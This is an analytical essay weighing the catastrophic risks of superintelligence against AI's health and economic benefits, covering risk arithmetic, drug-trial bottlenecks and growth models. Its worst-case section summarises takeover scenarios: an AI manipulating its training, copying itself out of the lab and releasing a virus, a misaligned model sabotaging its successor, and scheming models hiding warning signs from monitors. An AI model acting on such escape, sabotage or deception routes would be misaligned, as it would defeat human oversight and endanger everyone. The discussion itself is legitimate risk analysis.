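# Preparing for catastrophic superintelligence while pursuing AI's benefits for health and prosperity

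## What is being weighed, and the terms used

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many leading AI companies say they aim to do so in the coming decade. Such a system might cure diseases and raise incomes faster than any earlier technology. It might also kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Societies therefore have to decide whether to build it, how fast to proceed, and what to prepare beforehand.

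As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics (the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November), and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Methods for monitoring these models and for aligning them, which means getting them to pursue what people intend, are still imperfect.

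### Superintelligence and existential catastrophe

Definitions of superintelligence differ a little, and the differences could matter in law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, describes superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, refers only to "most cognitive tasks". A ban worded with "most" would take effect much earlier than one worded with "essentially all".

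An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including an irreversible loss of control over AI. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) lists extinction as one of four kinds. Another is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, for instance because a stable world regime blocks further change. Under that classification, an irreversible global ban on advanced AI might itself be an existential catastrophe.

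Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions and asks, among other things, whether the term should refer to a loss of potential or of expected value. If a disaster left humanity only a slim chance of full recovery, humanity's potential would arguably be intact, but the expected value of its future would have fallen sharply.

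Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 82 million expected deaths, even though the actual number will be either zero or 8.2 billion. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats this risk as equal to the certain death of 82 million people, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. But he concedes that many people instinctively reject this equivalence, and that their instinct could justify more caution than his models do.

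### From a hazard to a probability

Some writers express the danger as a single probability, incurred on the day someone switches superintelligence on. Others use a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. To compare the two, readers have to convert one into the other.

If the hazard is 1% a month, the probability of getting through a year without catastrophe is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The probability of catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11%. This is slightly below the 12% that adding the monthly hazards would give, because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed without catastrophe. The error from adding grows over longer periods. The same hazard gives about 45% over five years, where adding would give 60%, and about 70% over ten years, where adding would give an impossible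 120%.

Economists usually write this in continuous form. If δ is the hazard per year and T is the number of years, the probability of survival is e^(−δT). Jones applies this to a hazard of 1% a year for 40 years and gets a survival probability of 0.67, or a one-in-three chance of extinction. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is a hazard of a little over 1% a year. If the hazard changes over time, δT is replaced by the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the period.

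*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a lab might pace its work. It divides the danger from AI into a "state hazard", which depends on the level of capability already reached, and a "step hazard", which comes from advancing further. A pause in development removes the step hazard but not the state hazard.

### Value of a statistical life

Comparing deaths with income requires a common unit, usually the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people are willing to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would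 be $10 million. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

US agencies routinely use such figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones (2025) applies the idea to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head.

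That step is a stretch, because the EPA usually applies the method to rules that change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 1% risk is ten times as large. The method fails for very large risks, since nobody can pay more than they have. The dollar figures are good evidence that people would give up a lot to avoid a 1% chance of death, but much weaker evidence of exactly how much.

### Two ways to get it wrong

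Developing superintelligence too fast could end in a catastrophe that more time would have prevented. The catastrophe would harm everyone alive, with the young losing the most years of life, and would prevent later generations from being born.

The harm from delaying too long is spread less evenly. About 170,000 people die every day, and this figure is central to the argument in Bostrom (2026). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People who are old or gravely ill may not live to see a benefit that arrives ten years late. Poor people have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain if it succeeds. Someone young, healthy and comfortable can wait for better odds. Bostrom concludes that these groups have conflicting interests in the timing, although he grants that an old person may care more about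 a grandchild's prospects than about their own.

For society as a whole, it is mostly true that only the first error is irreversible, since a government can lift a pause but nobody can undo an extinction. But lifting a pause would not help the people who had died during it.

How long it is worth delaying superintelligence depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist now and not those of people who might exist later. His 2012 paper counted future people in full. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives, and cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million of them. On those numbers, hardly any delay is too long, provided that it lowers the risk and does not become permanent.

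### Why the benefits and the danger go together

The benefits and danger of AI can't be estimated separately and then subtracted, because the possibilities are, in Jones's word, "correlated": the AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival. A system that can do original science better and faster than any human team might find cures for cancer and heart disease, but the same ability would make it hard to control if its goals were wrong, and useful to anyone who wanted a new weapon.

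A forecast must assume the same level of AI capability when estimating benefits and risks. An optimist who expects AI to end most disease is assuming a very powerful system, so they cannot use the low risk estimate of a sceptic who thinks AI will amount to a better search engine. If the sceptic is right, there is little to fear from AI and also little to lose by slowing it down.

Jones bases the correlation between AI's benefits and dangers on his judgement of how the technology works, and he does not measure it. It may be weaker than he suggests. The Future of Life Institute's statement distinguishes "innovative AI tools", which it says may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", from superintelligence, which it calls for prohibiting. If specialised tools can deliver most of the medical gains, policy could restrict superintelligence without losing most of those gains.

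### The delay against the risk: an illustration

A simple sum shows how the two errors trade off. It is an illustration only, and two of its inputs are invented.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give nearly the same number, 63 million for 2025, and a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI would avert a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6.2 million deaths that it would have averted. If waiting lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 82 million expected lives. That is about 13 times as many, so a delay of up to about 13 years would be worth accepting for that reduction in risk.

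The demographic data are solid and affect the calculation only through the ratio of the world's population to its yearly deaths, which is about 132. The break-even delay is 132 years multiplied by the cut in extinction risk and divided by the share of deaths that AI would avert. With the ratio fixed, the result depends entirely on those last two numbers, and nobody has measured either.

| Cut in extinction risk | AI averts 1% of deaths | 10% of deaths | 50% of deaths | All deaths |
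|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage point | 13 years | 1.3 years | 3 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 percentage point | 132 years | 13 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 percentage points | 1,320 years | 132 years | 26 years | 13 years |

Given Jones's correlation, AI that could avert nearly all deaths would probably also be dangerous enough that careful work could remove several percentage points of risk. The plausible cases therefore lie closer to the table's diagonal from upper left to lower right than to the other two corners. Along that diagonal, the break-even delay stays within years or a few decades.

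The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. It counts lives rather than years of life, although most people who die today are old and would gain fewer years from an ordinary cure than the average person would lose in an extinction. Counting years would favour a longer delay, unless AI also reversed ageing, and counting future generations would favour a longer one still. Including the state hazard would favour a shorter delay. If remaining in the current state carried even a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, each year of waiting would add 8.2 million expected deaths, and the break-even delay would drop from 13 years to under six (unless the one-point gain already allows for that). The gain also depends on what people do during the delay. A pause in which nobody does any safety work would lose just as many lives without producing the gain.

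### Can preparation and progress go together?

Many people who take both the risks and the benefits of AI seriously would like to avoid trading one off against the other. They claim that societies can prepare for a catastrophe from superintelligence while continuing to pursue AI's benefits for health and prosperity. How plausible this is depends on what "prepare" includes.

Some preparation takes money and attention but hardly delays AI's benefits. A government can write a contingency plan, which sets out in advance who will act, in response to what warning sign, and with what powers. It can also fund safety research and invest in societal resilience, the capacity of institutions, infrastructure and health systems to absorb harm from AI and recover. These measures would delay a new cancer drug only where they draw on the same scarce researchers and computers.

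Other measures slow or stop AI development. Pacing means slowing development of the most capable AI to gain time for safety work. A risk ceiling caps the hazard rate that a developer may impose, and a developer who reaches the cap has to wait. A moratorium stops the work outright. These measures do conflict with pursuing AI's benefits, and the calculation above applies to every month of delay.

A contingency plan can fall on both sides of the divide. If it provides for a pause, it has almost no downside until its trigger (the event or test result agreed in advance to set it off) occurs, but the downside may be large after that. Before the trigger occurs, the plan provides option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

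The main positions differ chiefly over how much slowing to accept, and when:

- **Halt now.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would set conservative limits on AI development at once, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.
- **Prohibit until safe.** The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, with other AI tools left alone, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.
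- **Pace.** *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* supports a month of delay when the danger it takes out of later development exceeds the danger of waiting.
- **Prepare broadly.** MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, urge work now on a wide range of problems, since some of them, such as a small group using AI to seize power, could arrive before any superintelligence is available to help.
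- **Hurry, then pause briefly.** Bostrom favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and being ready to slow down just before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth".
- **Do not stop alone.** The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes in order to answer it, objects that a unilateral moratorium would delay innovation and "hand an enormous advantage to China".

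## How AI could improve health and incomes, and whether that needs superintelligence

How much a society loses by slowing AI depends on how much AI would have improved health and incomes, and how soon. It also depends on whether specialised tools and today's general-purpose models could deliver most of those gains, or whether the largest ones need superintelligence.

### A century of medicine in a decade

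The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even if one copy fell short of superintelligence, millions working together probably would not, so the forecast does not describe a safe middle option.

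Amodei starts from the history of biology, where most progress follows from a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, that give scientists new ways to measure or change living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and guesses that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, so the forecast depends almost entirely on that guess.

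The history supports the weaker claim that some discoveries clearly could have come earlier. But a scientist who makes several of them may also have had better equipment, colleagues and funding than other scientists, and AI would not automatically supply those.

If the guess is right, doctors would be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cancer deaths might fall by 95% or more, and people might live to about 150. Amodei concedes that he used no rigorous method to draw up this list. He also does not think intelligence is enough by itself, and names five things that limit it:

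- The physical world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing or poor, and biologists rarely get data that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict well.
- People impose constraints, through laws, trial requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments.
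- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects the first four to loosen with time, since a very capable system might find laboratory substitutes for animal experiments or help reform clinical trials. But he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay about his forecast, argues that even the slower pace would require faster experiments and better data.

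### From an idea to a patient

A new treatment goes through six stages before it lengthens anyone's life, and AI helps much more with some than with others.

| Stage | Where AI saves time | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Forming hypotheses, planning and analysing experiments | Growing cells and animals |
| Candidate treatment | Choosing a target in the body, designing molecules | Making and testing the molecules |
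| Clinical trials | Picking sites, matching patients to trials | Recruiting patients, waiting for outcomes |
| Approval | Drafting the application | Regulators' review and requirements |
| Manufacture | Planning production | Building plants, checking batches |
| Delivery | Planning logistics, modelling epidemics | Money, clinics, corruption, patients' trust |

So far the clearest time savings are in the second stage. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a candidate drug, compared with two and a half to four years traditionally. Trials then take longer. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which draws on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 tests safety in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and takes up to two years. Phase 3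 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years.

Using mid-range values for each step, a conventional drug takes a little over three years to design and a little over four to test in trials, or about seven and a half years in all. At Insilico's pace, the total would fall to five and a half years. Even if a system could design candidates instantly, trials would still take more than four years, not counting animal tests, the gaps between phases and the FDA's review.

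Amodei suggested in an interview that clinical trials might also shorten to about a year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But staff still have to recruit a thousand patients at ten sites, ship vials that must stay cold, satisfy regulators and wait for side effects to appear.

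Amodei's partial answer is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. Researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators also act faster when the benefit is obvious, as they did when they approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. A higher success rate would help too, even if no single trial got shorter. Raising it from 10% to 50% would cut the average number of candidates needed for each success from ten to two, which could save decades where each attempt builds on the failure of the last.

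Neither point removes the wait for the outcome itself. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and its phase 3 trials succeed 83.7% of the time, against 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these odds have not been enough to attract much investment. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because a trial has to show fewer fractures, and fractures are rare. Companies typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and spend $500 million to $1 billion. A trial of a drug that prevented every fracture would need fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

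Long trials also discourage investment in some diseases. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts short-term measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. If AI produces many more good drug candidates and trials stay as they are, the extra money will probably go to diseases where trials give quick results.

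Reform could change that without superintelligence, and much of it would need little AI. Regulators can accept a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density, for example, can be measured in place of fractures. Getting regulators to accept it took 12 years, mainly because companies held the trial data separately and nobody had much reason to fund a result that everyone could use. Governments can also let small early trials begin sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most of these trials and the regulator is only notified. Teslo's informal interviews suggest that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

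Amodei himself is more cautious about delivery. He points out that many existing health measures have not reached everyone, and that output per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States. He estimates that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. New inventions can make delivery easier, though corruption and weak institutions would remain obstacles. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, could be far simpler to distribute than a drug that patients need at every infection.

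### Results from the clinic and the laboratory

It is debatable whether today's models meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI, so the period his prediction covers may not have started. The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore cannot settle whether he is right, but they give some idea of how far AI has progressed.

The best evidence from patients comes from a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups (HealthDay, 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious spots for them (Lund University).

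Radiologists who worked with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those who worked without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, radiologists detected 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it.

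The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening and which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference, about 11 women in a group of 53,000, was not statistically significant. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure. Establishing whether it prevents deaths would take many more years. AI could still make screening easier to provide, since radiologists are in short supply.

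OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes much earlier-stage work, in which general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the body, and a partner company made and tested 322 of them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

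The successes were also uneven across targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a summary in Japanese, lists 18 successes for one target and one for another. In a second experiment, the model rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. Besides binding to its target, a medicine must be stable, specific, active and safe.

AIAIAI.FYI's tracker lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026, and two earlier AI candidates that failed, one in phase 1 and one in phase 2. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA will decide on in mid-March 2027. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the pill completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for its main rival. It looks like a good drug, but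 it is unclear how much credit AI deserves, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. There is also no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target, a protein involved in scarring, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose, taken once a day, could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The result is promising but fragile, because the trial's four groups averaged fewer than 20 patients each. In July 2026, the company announced a phase 3 trial with 320 patients and a year of treatment, which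 will be a much better test.

AI has not yet driven drug development, according to Primack and Rychlewski (2026) in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, and the record so far supports them. Investors are betting that this will change. One company, Isomorphic, raised $5 billion, Dogum (2026) reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. But Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

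### From automated tasks to incomes

Slow steps also limit how much AI can raise incomes. AI may take over a task and do it far faster, but national productivity rises only in proportion to that task's share of the economy. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, estimates that AI has already raised productivity in software by 25%. If software work made up 2% of the economy (an invented figure), that would be a one-time gain of 0.5% in total output.

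In the simplest model that Jones discusses, income per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1.3% and α at one third, incomes grow by about 2% a year. Raising α to two thirds would double that rate. But machines have been taking over tasks for 150 years, through engines, electricity and computers, and US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

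Jones therefore prefers a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest essential ones hold back the rest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Let θ be the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ a measure, here below 1, of how easily one task substitutes for another. As automation continues, people concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. In the long run this adds θ/(1 − σ) to growth. For illustration, if σ is 0.5 and θ is 1%, that is 2% a year, and if AI raised θ to 3%, it would be 6%. In this model, AI raises growth only if it speeds up automation.

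In Jones's low case, AI does not speed up growth at all. Perhaps electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing, and AI is the next idea that will hold it at 2% for a while longer. In his high case, machines take over every research task. New ideas then appear at a rate of K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines, A is the stock of existing ideas and φ is how much old ideas help in finding new ones. Unlike researchers, machines can be built from the economy's output. More machines find more ideas, which raise output and allow more machines to be built. If φ is above zero, the result could be what he calls a growth explosion.

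The 10% annual growth he uses in a thought experiment lies between the two. Over 25 years, incomes would grow 1.6-fold at 2% a year and nearly 11-fold at 10%.

The long record of steady 2% growth fits the low case but is only weak evidence against the high case, since electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Jones himself expects AI to change much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

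Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years at that rate would multiply sub-Saharan Africa's output per head by about six, to some $12,400. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, so the scenario requires twice the best precedent, in countries with weaker institutions.

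Higher output would not automatically raise most households' incomes either. Jones thinks wages can stay high as long as people still do the essential tasks that machines cannot, and gives radiologists as an example, which fits the Swedish trial. Once machines can do everything cheaply, incomes would depend on who owns the machines and how governments redistribute the proceeds.

### Doing without superintelligence

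Some opponents of superintelligence say that the sick do not need it. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes two arguments. The first is that waiting loses no lives, because a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the people it was supposed to save. Anyone who thinks the danger is much lower can reject that. The second, which depends less on their view of the risk, is that ordinary biomedical research can continue, narrow AI can speed it up, and doctors can preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime until medicine can revive them.

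A good deal of evidence supports them on narrow AI. The Swedish radiologists used a system for reading mammograms, and Insilico's software for finding targets and designing molecules produced rentosertib. Even OpenAI built a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, for stem-cell research with the company Retro Biosciences.

But general-purpose models are starting to do this work too. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at docking (predicting how a small molecule fits a protein), while a specialised model scored 50%. On a test of designing proteins around a fixed structural feature, an internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. These were computer tests, and the models may have partly memorised some of them. In the laboratory experiment on binding, GPT-6.2 still relied on specialised models to supply the sequences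 and choose candidates. Narrow tools therefore remain useful, but a rule that allowed only narrow tools would probably already give up some medical progress.

That is an objection to allowing only narrow tools, but a much weaker objection to limiting superintelligence, since GPT-6.2 is not superintelligent. A government could leave such models in use and still stop the development of more advanced ones. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want people to avoid anything that moves the world "even incrementally closer" to superintelligence. Taken literally, that would stop most further development of general models, so their policy would hold back medicine more than their essay suggests.

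Amodei's view of science is a harder problem for those who would rely on narrow AI. He thinks the big acceleration will come from a "virtual biologist" that chooses the questions, invents methods and runs experiments, and that a tool for analysing data cannot replace it. If so, narrow AI would speed up single steps without much changing the rate of major discoveries. Rentosertib, a drug in phase 3, is a partial counterexample because specialised software chose its target, but one drug doesn't show that narrow AI could speed up discovery tenfold.

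Slow trials weaken the case for needing superintelligence. Once design takes a year and trials take four, more intelligence in design can save at most one more year. A superintelligence might shorten trials by reliably predicting what a drug will do in people, but Teslo doubts that AI can come close to this without much more data from human trials, which take time to run. For diseases whose trials give results quickly, specialised tools, existing general models and trial reform could plausibly deliver much of what Amodei predicts, though probably over several decades. Even if the narrow-AI argument is right, patients would die in those decades whom faster progress with superintelligence might have saved.

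Brain preservation is supposed to cover those patients, but it is the weakest of the three alternatives. No one has ever revived a person from a preserved brain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. That may be true, but they assume without evidence that present methods preserve what matters. Preservation might be a reasonable gamble for someone who is dying anyway, but a health policy could not count it as lives saved.

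Incomes are different. If the slowest essential task holds back all the others, automating most research would boost growth, but growth would explode only once the last of it was automated. Narrow tools are therefore unlikely to produce Jones's high case. Systems that could would have to match human researchers at everything, and would either be close to superintelligence or be very good at building it.

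### Ageing

Current tools look least adequate for slowing ageing, compared with the other health benefits. Amodei argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so doubling it again to 150 would be on trend if AI compressed a century of progress into a much shorter time. As he admits, the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different biological problem. He also points out that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. This evidence makes longer human lives conceivable but gives little indication of how soon they could be achieved.

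Even with superintelligence, the problem of slow trials would be most extreme for treatments that target ageing. To show that a treatment slows ageing, researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. Amodei hopes that reliable markers of ageing would give an answer sooner, and he grants that scientists might double the human lifespan within his ten-year timeframe without yet knowing it. But researchers have to show that a marker predicts longer life before a regulator can rely on it, and validating bone density as a marker, a far simpler case, took 12 years.

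Someone aged 85 might sensibly take an unproven treatment because it improves a biomarker, if the alternative is to die before the trial ends. In that case, a superintelligence could lengthen lives well before anyone had demonstrated the effect, and old people would have a strong reason to want it soon. Bostrom's argument for an early launch assumes very long lives after a success, and in Jones's models, the acceptable risk of extinction is far higher when AI also cuts mortality. Both therefore rely on the kind of benefit that is hardest to test in advance.

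## The worst cases and how likely they are judged to be

Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so estimates of the danger from superintelligence depend on reasoning about causes, expert opinion, and the behaviour of much weaker AI systems. Most of the reasoning concerns three routes to disaster: AI systems escape human control, someone uses AI to kill people on a huge scale, or a few people use it to take power permanently.

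### Loss of control to misaligned AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument for this outcome into six steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in order to dispute them. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
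4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's version, each of the six steps is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. If each step has an 80% chance, the catastrophe has a 26% chance, and if each has a 50% chance, it has less than a 2% chance. Moderate disagreements about every step can therefore lead to very different estimates of the total.

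The six steps don't specify how an AI would take over. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that manipulates its own training, copies itself out of the lab and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computers and physical resources. *Our first project*, by the AI Futures Project, presents a more gradual scenario called AI 2027, in which each model helps build and align the next until a misaligned one makes sure its successor is worse. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, finds AI 2027 much more realistic than the book's scenario because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability.

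Barak also expects warning signs. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning they misread instructions, cut corners or break common-sense rules, but rarely pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. As long as that holds, one model can monitor another without the two colluding. He grants that scheming could emerge in more capable models, and a model that schemed well would try to hide the warning signs.

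There may also be little time to act on them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Others expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project at more than 50%.

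People could probably reverse an early failure by shutting the system down and repairing the damage. That would be much harder once copies were running on unidentified computers. Recovery would probably be impossible if the AI controlled its own supply of energy and machines.

### AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks

A deliberate attack requires a person or group that wants mass deaths, the knowledge, materials and equipment to cause them, and a failure by everyone else to notice or contain the attack. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) worry most about engineered pandemics. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could increase that number, and with it the risk, by orders of magnitude.

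The risk would rise that steeply only if knowledge were the main obstacle and the newly capable people were as likely to attack as those already able to. Barak points out that attackers also have to obtain materials, make a weapon and distribute it without being caught, though he thinks bioweapons depend more on information than chemical or nuclear weapons do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. So some groups do have the motive but have lacked the competence, which AI might supply.

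Developers can test what a model knows about pathogens before they release it, which may give some warning of the capability, but an attack might come without warning. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. Given the progress of open-source models, Barak expects that developers will not always be able to keep information about pathogens from people. He would use the time that restrictions provide to develop early detection, rapid vaccines and screening of DNA orders.

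Survivors of such an attack could usually rebuild, even if it killed millions. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed nearly everyone or caused a permanent collapse. A large cyberattack would be easier to recover from, and Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity.

### Permanent concentration of power

An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could still help that owner take over a country. Governments depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order, resign or leak. Barak worries about AI systems that would do none of these things if a government told them to pursue its opponents. To seize power this way, a leader or company would need privileged access to the best models, and courts and legislatures would have to adapt too slowly to stop them. For their rule to be permanent, they would also have to prevent anyone from removing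 them.

Much of this would happen in public, through laws, appointments and contracts, so there could be years of warning. But each step might look defensible when taken, and people could disagree about the danger until resistance was difficult. Dictatorships have often ended because allies defected or crowds grew too large to control. Automated surveillance and policing might prevent both, although nobody knows whether such a regime could last for centuries.

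Remedies for misuse can make this danger worse. For example, limiting the best models to a few trusted users keeps terrorists from using them but gives the trusted users an advantage over everyone else. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will most likely be through a "hot mess" of many smaller failures with no single cause, which would be hard to plan for in any of these three ways.

### The estimates

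In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and published it in a journal two years later. They asked one random group for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second group got a version of the question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third got the original question limited to the next 100 years.

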